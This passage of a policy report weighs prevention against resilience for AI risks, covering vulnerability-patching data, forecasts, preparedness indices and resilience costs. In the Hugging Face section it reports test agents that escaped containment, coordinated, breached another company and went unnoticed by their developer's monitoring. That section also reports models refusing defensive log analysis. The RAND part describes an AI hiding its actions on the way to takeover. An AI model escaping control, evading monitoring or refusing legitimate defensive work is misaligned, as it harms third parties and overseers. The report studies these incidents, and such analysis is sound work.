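| Maintainers received a report | 5,087, including 3,225 without an outside check |
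| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says that human checking is the bottleneck and that the company has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

Some critics think even the figure of 629 fixed flaws is too high. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them after early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the disagreement to two different counts. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

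The larger count better measures how much safer the software has become, and it has been rising faster than VulnCheck's figures suggest. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 421 in early September, so maintainers fixed about 200 flaws in two months. Even at that pace, they would need more than three years to fix the other flaws already reported.

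The true backlog is probably smaller, because not every report describes a serious flaw. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. But false alarms take time too. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026) describes maintainers who have to work out how much each report matters and whether the accompanying fix will break something else.

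Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average only includes flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases and may overstate how comfortably patching fits within a four-month buffer. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Anthropic's security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed to the companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. If that is right, a defender's head start depends more on paid staff than on having the best model. In August, Anthropic gave more defenders access to its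 newer model, Mythos 5, and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

A released fix still has to reach users, and the Firefox experiment described earlier showed how cheaply an open-weight model can exploit the delay. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build attacks from less information than a released fix reveals, such as public clues about a flaw that maintainers are still trying to keep quiet.

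VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Defenders may have fixed the others before attackers could exploit them, or attackers may not have been interested in them. The count therefore cannot show how many attacks Glasswing prevented.

### A flaw that nobody had to patch

Finding a weakness is most useful before anyone depends on the product. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering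 cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026).

Each extra bit of strength doubles the work of breaking a key, so halving a key's strength cuts that work by far more than half. A million computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about ten million billion years to try every 128-bit key, but only about five hours to try every 64-bit key.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September. No equipment had to be replaced, because nobody was using HAWK yet. If the attack had been found ten years after adoption, the signatures might have been built into cars and power stations, and replacing them could have taken years. The weakened encryption of the 1990s was still causing security problems in 2015. The same ability also threatens signature schemes already in use, so such AI review is most valuable before governments choose a standard.

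### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, looking for information that would help them with the test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack.

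The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days of that time. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they reached, among other things, an internal database, passwords and keys used by the company's services, some source code and five customer datasets.

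Two layers of prevention failed. The barrier around the test did not contain the agents, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop them while they were attacking another company. OpenAI says its security team noticed the activity internally, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI only realised its models were responsible after Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Both companies agree that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before they made contact.

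Hugging Face's own defences therefore ended the attack. The company uses AI to sort through security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intruders. It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the software the company distributes was clean and that there was no evidence the intruding agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. That kept the breach from spreading to the many people who download from the platform.

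But luck also played a part. The agents were looking for information about a test and had no reason to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, noted that whenever they sent a destructive command to its cloud systems, they asked for it to be simulated rather than carried out. Most of their actions failed. A malicious intruder with the same access might have deleted a great deal in two and a half days. The breach therefore shows that a well-equipped company can evict AI agents that behave cautiously, but a resilience strategy would need more than that.

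Cleanup took longer than stopping the attack. According to SANS Institute's *SEC536*, the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because stray code from OpenAI's test was indistinguishable from real malware.

The clean-up also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face says this is no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run themselves before an attack. Developers could also give trusted defenders fuller access. Anthropic had announced such a programme for vetted security professionals by May, but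 it helps only those who complete the vetting before they need the access.

Much of the burden fell on people who had no part in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face did the rebuilding and advised its users to replace their access tokens. The Cloud Security Alliance lists liability and insurance for such incidents among the open questions. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

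After the attack, which had spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face closed the openings the agents had used, tightened its controls and set up alerts that reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved and cut off its own researchers' access to it.

Those changes address the opening and one model, but perhaps not the reason the agents attacked. METR has called for independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

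### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than four times the combined losses of the four companies in the NotPetya table. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported the same month that Binance's own investigation found the hackers had prepared for months, using sham job interviews and a hijacked AI tool.

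The tool belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, safeguards on the attackers' models would have made little difference. Binance could have reduced the danger by limiting what the tool could do and requiring several separate approvals to move so much money.

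Stolen money is also harder to recover than a damaged computer system. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers from clean copies, but a copy of Binance's records would not bring back the stolen cryptocurrency. Usually no central authority can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so unless police or other exchanges freeze the money, Binance, its insurers or its customers bear the loss.

Banks have more chances to step in. Mythos Preview helped one bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The sum was much smaller than the Binance loss, but the bank had time to act before the money was gone. When nobody can undo an action, a delay before it takes effect limits the harm from a failure, as a backup does elsewhere.

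### Failures that nobody reports

Hugging Face detected the breach because it had good monitoring, and could analyse the attack because it had its own AI specialists and computers. A school or a small water company might never have noticed a similar breach. OpenAI said its models had broken into four accounts on four services and that it would notify the services' owners, so some of them may not have known. Published incidents therefore probably make detection and recovery look faster than they are for most organisations.

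Some successes also go unreported, because a safeguard that stops someone from planning an attack usually leaves no incident to report. Cornelißen points out that outsiders also can't see the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products through Glasswing. Tests like AISI's partly solve this problem, because AISI chooses which systems to attack and counts its failed attacks as well as its successful ones.

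Like the history of earlier technologies, this record cannot include an unrecoverable failure, however good the reporting. The Hugging Face breach is the closest case so far, because AI agents acted outside their developer's control for about four days before people stopped them. The agents were poorly hidden and had a narrow aim. A more capable system that concealed its actions might not trigger the alerts that worked in July.

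## Scenario studies, forecasts and measures of preparedness

Researchers cannot observe an AI failure that society did not survive, so they have tried to estimate what would happen in one. Some have worked through imagined catastrophes in detail, while others have asked forecasters for probabilities or scored how well countries are prepared.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 the American think tank RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone,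 and left aside whether it would try. In terms of the three-factor model, they assumed the catastrophe had started and examined whether anybody would survive.

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Why people might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with every warhead in the world | People are too dispersed, and some farmland would stay usable |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
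| Ordinary climate change | No | People would move to places that were still habitable |
| Deliberate manipulation of the climate | Plausibly, if international monitors missed it | They might have nowhere left to go |

These judgements rely heavily on human adaptability. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000. People isolate themselves and migrate in an emergency even without a resilience policy. These responses are also much less reliable against an adversary that searches for survivors.

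Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. He considers it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. The team therefore did not confirm its hypothesis, although press coverage made the result sound reassuring. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present but could still cause considerable devastation.

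Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on chemicals that heat the planet, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. His study is optimistic because people adapt well, but it recommends mostly prevention. Only the surveillance is clearly a resilience measure. Reducing nuclear weapons and restricting the chemicals are prevention applied outside the AI model, since they take away the means of destruction.

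The method has an obvious gap, since three people can only examine dangers they have thought of. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory objects that a more capable system would have no reason to keep to these routes, and that a takeover requires far fewer deaths than extinction. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. After taking control, an AI system could pursue any other goals without a time limit.

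Rotterdam is a somewhat loaded example, because the Dutch army had already fought a much stronger invader for four days, and allies freed the country five years later. A reader of the reply also pointed out that RAND chose its narrow scope deliberately. But the objection matters a great deal for the choice between prevention and resilience, because 800,000 people hiding from an AI system would have lost control of their future. RAND's result is evidence about extinction and has little bearing on permanent loss of control.

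### Turning impossible recoveries into costly ones

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes losses of control that would be extremely costly to reverse from those that would be impossible to reverse. A response plan is no use in the impossible cases, so Gruetzemacher wants society to take measures beforehand that would make them reversible, even if at extreme cost. One proposal is to build cryptographic locks into the hardware of autonomous machines, so that they run only with human authorisation. Another is to give people physical switches that can quickly shut down energy infrastructure. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that apply even to a superintelligent system, so that people do not have to outwit it.

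Some of those limits are firmer than others. A system cannot compute without electricity, however capable it is. A cryptographic lock can fail if its mathematics has a weakness or if the people who hold the keys are deceived. The attack on HAWK showed that an AI model can find a weakness that experts had missed for two years.

Gruetzemacher's second argument is that leaders can order an emergency shutdown sooner if society has prepared its food supply, medicines and backup power. Cutting off networks could break supply chains, and cutting off power could stop the equipment that keeps patients alive. Leaders who expect such a disaster may hesitate until it is too late.

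A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI system may be out of control, and would kill 50 million people if it were. Judged by expected deaths, a government should shut the networks down once the probability of a real threat exceeds C/(s × L), where C is the number of deaths the shutdown would cause, s is the chance that it works and L is the 50 million deaths it could avert. The other figures are invented too:

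| Deaths from the shutdown | Chance that it works | Shut down if the probability of a real threat exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 2% |
| 1 million | 50% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.4% |

If preparation cuts the harm of a shutdown by 90%, a government can justify ordering one when the threat is only a tenth as probable. False alarms would then be more common, though each would do less damage. If the threat were extinction, the calculation would favour a shutdown at a tiny probability even without preparation. Leaders might still refuse, because the shutdown would be certain to cause deaths and they would be responsible for them.

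Gruetzemacher expects preparation to deter a hostile system as well, by making the outcome of a takeover harder to predict. But deterrence could backfire, because a system that predicts a low chance of success may wait until it is more capable. People would then lose the warning from a failed early attempt, one of the few warnings they can hope for. A national off switch would also be an attractive target for ordinary attackers.

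Still, Gruetzemacher's argument is one of the few for resilience that address the worst case directly, and food reserves and spare power would also be useful after a storm. Gruetzemacher thinks such measures are politically easier than a pause in AI development, which seems right for food reserves but less obvious for a switch that can black out a country. The framework is untested, and it leaves out how anyone would notice the loss of control. That is a large omission, given how long OpenAI reportedly took to recognise its own agents at Hugging Face.

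### Forecasts of epidemics

Scenarios can show what is possible without showing how likely it is. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The survey, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 according to TIME, asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that probability.

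The middle column gives the experts' median forecast. The last column shows the cumulative risk over a decade if the risk stayed the same every year.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
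| The same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* defines the safeguards in the last row as closed weights for the most capable models and protection against jailbreaks. Under the screening measure, companies that make synthetic DNA would have a legal duty to check both their orders and their customers. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25% for the same scenario, rather than with the 1.5% that TIME used, which belongs to a different one. In the experts' view, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in the 1.25% scenario.

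The whole fall comes from prevention, and none of it from vaccines, cleaner air or quicker detection of outbreaks. Safeguards stop the model from helping an attacker, and screening stops the attacker from getting the material, so both act before anyone falls ill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, lists DNA screening as a resilience measure because it helps resist a shock. Even under that classification, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from screening, because the 0.4% is a forecast for both measures together.

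Those later defences also affect the forecasts, because an epidemic counts only if it kills more than 100,000 people. If the world contained outbreaks quickly, the figure in every row would be lower. The experts must have assumed some level of response when they gave the baseline, but the table does not show how much a better response would help.

The 0.4% is a forecast for a policy that governments have yet to adopt, and the conditions it assumes do not hold today. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Harvard's Belfer Center still recommends that the US government require screening of all such orders, including private ones, and enforce safeguards on the most advanced models.

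### How good are the forecasters?

Most of the panel did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a couple of months after the survey closed. By the panel's estimates, this meant the risk had already reached 1.5%.

A laboratory trial then surprised forecasters in the opposite direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks in molecular biology. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some without their biological safeguards. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters beforehand what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

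| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast overall | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI gave the novices no measurable help. But the percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models tested are more than a year old, and today's are much stronger. Still, the 1.5% forecast depends on inferring a dangerous ability from a test score, and the trial weakens that inference.

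The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

Of the 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after seeing the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. (This survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.) When asked to suppose that a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they put the risk at 0.7%.

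The forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, or from one such outbreak in 20,000 years to one in a century. A government could hardly base a budget on a 200-fold range. The forecasts are more useful for comparing policies, because someone who greatly overestimates the baseline risk may still be right that two measures would remove most of the added risk, although nobody has tested that judgement either.

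### Scoring a country's preparedness

A government could measure how ready it is for disasters instead of predicting them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods that planners use for natural disasters and infrastructure failures. It sorts measurable indicators into three groups, shown here for cyberattacks.

| Group | Meaning | Possible indicators |
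|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on digital services, severity of past attacks |
| Coping capacity | Means to respond and recover straight after a shock | Incident tracking, number of security specialists, speed of patching |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce risk over the following years | Training of new specialists, security standards, protection of critical infrastructure |

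The speed of patching is the most valuable of these indicators because it would help to supply the number missing from the adaptation-buffer calculation. Other indicators are cruder. For example, Gandhi and colleagues suggest counting a country's users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a stand-in for its security specialists, though most programmers don't specialize in security.

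Gandhi and colleagues used public data to try the framework on Australia. The exercise pointed to sensible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and better security practice in government. It did not produce a score, and without an agreed standard or figures for other countries, the researchers could not tell whether Australia's preparations were adequate. They also warn that nobody knows how to weight the indicators or how they affect one another, and they call the framework a preliminary input to planning.

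The second of those problems can make a score misleading even if every indicator is accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. An assessment that scored airports and railways separately and then averaged the scores would have missed this dependence.

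### A preparedness index meets a pandemic

For biological risks, Gandhi and colleagues drew on the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It is one of the few preparedness scores that a global disaster has tested. The first edition, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first of 195 countries and the United Kingdom second. Within months Covid-19 was spreading, and both lost more people per head than many countries with much lower scores. Early studies found that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

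Raw death counts are a poor test, however, because high-scoring countries tend to be rich, with older populations and better records. In a hypothetical example, two countries have a million people each, and a disease kills 5% of infected people over 70 and 0.1% of everyone else. Infection is equally likely at every age.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 70 | 20% | 5% |
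| Share infected | 10% | 30% |
| Deaths | 1,080 | 1,035 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 100% | 50% |
| Reported deaths | 1,080 | about 520 |

Country A let only a third as many people catch the disease, yet it reports twice as many deaths.

In *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusting for age. After these corrections, countries that scored higher on the index tended to have lower mortality. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, but the corrections are reasonable and its critics should want them too.

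The reanalysis does not show that the top of the ranking was right, and it does not prove that preparedness caused the lower mortality, since wealth and good government may have contributed to both. In *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and territories. They found no clear link between preparedness scores and infection rates, but fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another. Stockpiles and plans are easy to count, but it is much harder to measure in advance whether leaders will use the plans and whether people will follow them.

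A preparedness index for AI would have the same weakness, and it would be harder to correct. Researchers could check its cyberattack indicators against the many attacks that happen every year, for instance by testing whether countries that patch faster suffer smaller losses. They have no such record for loss of control, so a high score there would reflect an untested opinion about which preparations matter.

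### Scoring companies

Companies' decisions also affect how well society copes. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapt the framework to companies that supply AI agents to others. A company adds to vulnerability when its agents spread widely and customers come to depend on them. It adds to coping capacity with tools that let customers detect and reverse a failure, and to adaptive capacity by looking for weaknesses and reporting what it finds. A company could therefore add to both capacities and still leave society more exposed because it sells so many agents.

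Simons and colleagues warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword that companies use to argue against regulation and to leave everyone else to adjust. Their framework partly addresses this by putting some of the responsibility back on companies.

They illustrated it with Microsoft, using the company's public documents. Such documents are easy to collect and compare, but they mostly record what a company intends. The 2019 health index had problems for a similar reason. In July 2026, what mattered at Hugging Face was how quickly an alert reached someone at a weekend, and an assessor would be more likely to learn that from an unannounced drill than from a policy document.

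### What experts make of the efforts so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, calls resilience efforts uneven and largely untested. It finds little concrete evidence that the proposed measures work against AI risks, and the examples it lists, such as quarantines and offline backups, were developed for other hazards. Their use against those hazards gives some reason for confidence, because a backup restores a computer whether or not the attacker used AI. There is less reason for confidence in measures such as labels on synthetic images or AI literacy courses, which address effects that AI itself creates.

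The report was published in February, before the summer's breach at Hugging Face, so its assessment is a little out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, says that case studies of AI incidents have improved the understanding of response and resilience. It says that response and resilience strategies are necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, and that preparing for unknown incidents is hard. Neither document treats resilience as a replacement for safeguards.

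Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center collected many more opinions for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026). It surveyed 386 experts, and more than 160 of them wrote essays. About 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. While 45% said people would be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient to that change, about half said people would be somewhat to very resilient. Many wanted institutions to take the lead because they thought individual grit and adjustment after the fact would not be enough.

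These percentages describe only the 386 people who answered. There is no list of all technology experts from which to draw a random sample, and people with strong views are more likely to reply and even more likely to write an essay. More replies would not fix this. The 45% is also a poor guide to whether society would survive an AI catastrophe, because the question was about living with AI that shapes most human activities and decisions. As Krueger complained, it also assumed that humans would survive.

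## What a resilience-first strategy would do, and what it would cost

Voters can hold a government to account for its preparations only if it sets targets it could miss. PCAST's *Cyber Physical Resilience*, a February 2024 report by the US president's science advisers, proposed such targets for infrastructure. Each essential service would have a minimum it must still deliver when things go wrong. A water company, for example, might have to get 20 litres a day to every household even after losing its computers.

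The same idea can apply to a whole strategy:

| Part of the strategy | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Secure software | How long the slowest tenth of hospitals, schools and water companies take to install an urgent fix |
| Defence against disease | Whether every DNA supplier screens its orders, how soon monitors would notice an outbreak, how many essential workers have a good mask |
| Services without AI | How many days power, food and payments would last without AI or networks |
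| Response | Who may order a shutdown, and when they last practised it |
| Human control | When staff last ran the service themselves |
| Model releases | Whether published rules state who gets a dangerous model first, and when others do |

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes RAND's case for planning around failure. Jackson borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. AI agents add to both problems because they behave unpredictably and act fast.

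One remedy is to restore some slack. Jackson's example is a purchasing agent that mistakenly enters thousands of orders for a part instead of one. If the supplier's system accepts at most ten orders an hour from any agent, and a person notices after three hours, the supplier has only 30 wrong orders to cancel. The limit costs almost nothing and works whether the agent was faulty, hijacked or badly instructed.

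### Software in hospitals, schools and waterworks

AI has made security flaws easy to find, so hospitals, schools and water companies mostly need help installing the fixes. A small waterworks may have no security staff, so a resilience strategy would pay for shared teams to visit, install updates and disconnect whatever they can't update. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also call for testers to use AI to simulate attacks on these organisations, and for bug bounties to cover more than tech companies' products.

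Some of the best protection isn't software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, which runs until 10 December 2026, is a project on services that keep people alive but have little capacity for cybersecurity. Its organisers expect that solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity. For example, a mechanical valve that limits how much chlorine a pump can add protects people whatever an attacker does to the pump's software.

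In September, OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment to defending essential services. Sharing all of it equally among the United States' roughly 50,000 community water systems would give each $20,000, well short of one security engineer's salary, and leave nothing for hospitals, schools or other countries.

Organisations also have less reason to protect themselves when their neighbours don't, which Jackson calls a weakest-link problem. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of a break-in that would cost it $20 million, and could prevent the break-in by spending $1.5 million. Protection is worth $2 million on average, so the company buys it. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that the same damage will reach the company through a careless supplier. Protection then helps only in the other half of cases, so it is worth $1 million and the company doesn't buy it. If every company reasons like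 this, none of them buys protection, although they would all be better off if they all did. A legal minimum standard would solve the problem, and so might a large enough subsidy.

Both of those need a capable government, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this is a weakness in their case. They blame "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism" for hobbling the US government. A president can act alone to restrict AI companies, but resilience needs laws, budgets and cooperation between agencies. If five agencies each have an independent 80% chance of doing their part on time, the chance that all five will is only 33%. Kapoor and Narayanan note that even policies both camps support, such as transparency and auditing, have not yet led to concrete federal action.

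But most resilience work doesn't need all five. If one state neglects its waterworks, the pumps in the next state are no less safe, whereas a ban on a dangerous model has to stop every developer. Weak government is therefore a better reason to start with measures that one agency or city can complete alone than to give up on resilience. It is also a strong argument against any plan to release dangerous models on the promise that public defences will be ready by a certain date.

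### DNA orders, outbreaks, air and masks

DNA suppliers screen orders by comparing them with the genes of dangerous organisms, and much of the cost comes from checking flagged orders. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them from people who plan harm. If screening catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff must examine about 10,000 orders to find the nine. At $100 each, that comes to $1 million a year. A government could easily afford this, but a small supplier might lose business to a rival that doesn't screen, unless the law requires every supplier to screen.

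Screening also reduces privacy. On these invented figures, about 1,100 innocent customers would have to explain their work for every dangerous one. This is much less intrusive than the wearable cameras Bostrom imagined, but suppliers would still hold records of who is studying which disease. A screening law could limit how long they keep these records and who may see them.

Other defences start to work once someone is ill. If cases double every three days, noticing an outbreak 12 days earlier means facing a sixteenth as many cases, for example 1,000 instead of 16,000. Laboratories can detect a virus in a district by looking for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. This doesn't identify anybody, provided that the authorities don't sample single buildings.

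Cleaning indoor air helps even when no one has detected the pathogen. In a well-mixed room with an infected person, the amount of virus in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to how fast the room clears it. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, a filter that cleans another four room volumes an hour cuts that level by two-thirds. If each filter cost $300 to buy and $100 a year to run, a school that put one in each of its 30 classrooms would spend $9,000 at the start and $3,000 a year after that. Reusable masks for 20 million essential workers would cost $600 million, assuming $30 each. Jackson thinks such measures would almost certainly be critical in the first phase of an engineered pandemic, before vaccines or other responses are available.

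Filters and masks also protect people from natural diseases, so counting their whole cost as a cost of AI would be misleading. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, favours defences that do not depend on which germ is spreading. These include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and keeping dangerous materials away from attackers.

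A rich country can't do all this only at home. If cases double every three days, an outbreak that starts where nobody is testing and goes unnoticed for an extra month will be about 1,000 times larger. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for laboratories in poor ones. They have less reason to pay for software there, because when hackers shut down a hospital in a poor country, most of the people who suffer live in that country. A strategy that relied on self-interest would probably leave such hospitals exposed.

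### Power, food and money when AI fails

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December, sets out a resilience agenda for infrastructure. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think utilities are repeating the pattern with AI, at higher stakes. They also point out that AI is becoming essential to running the power grid while itself depending on power, water and telecommunications.

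If a grid needs AI to restart and the data centres running that AI need the grid, neither can come back first. Engineers already plan for a similar problem, because most power stations need electricity to start. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, they used hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power, along with links to France and Morocco, and restored almost all of Spain's supply by the next morning. A resilience strategy would require a restart plan that works without AI, and would have engineers test it. It would also keep neighbouring grids from all running on the same AI system, since a failure of that system might leave no working neighbour to draw power from.

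Payments need a fallback as well. The Dutch central bank advised households in 2025 to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, to cover three days of essentials. A couple with two children would hold €200, and at 2% interest they would give up €4 a year. Cash only helps if shops can still take it, so the strategy would also need rules to ensure that they can. Jackson similarly advises anyone who lets an AI agent manage their money to keep a second account that the agent can't reach, so that the bills still get paid if the agent empties or locks the first.

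For food, the main cost is holding more stock. A supermarket chain that sells $10 million worth a day and keeps three extra days of tins and dry goods ties up $30 million. If storage and financing cost 8% of that a year, the chain spends $2.4 million, less than a tenth of a percent of its annual sales. But a rival that holds no extra stock will be slightly cheaper until an emergency comes, so this too probably needs public money or a rule that applies to every chain.

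Civil defence used to organise precautions like these. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls for the United States to strengthen it against AI-enabled cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and drone strikes on infrastructure, with roles for farmers, small businesses and heads of household as well as officials. Households can store water and cash but can't restart a grid, and a government that put most of its effort into advice for households would be shifting its own work onto them.

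### Reporting failures and practising the response

Responders to an AI incident must first find out what is happening. Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI reportedly learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Responders therefore also need reports from victims and bystanders.

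Jackson suggests a public hotline for AI misbehaviour, modelled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism, but acknowledges that the campaign produced information of limited accuracy and value. The hotline could also become a way for people to inform on each other. It would do less harm if it took reports about malfunctioning systems, such as an agent flooding a clinic with bookings, and not about what neighbours are typing.

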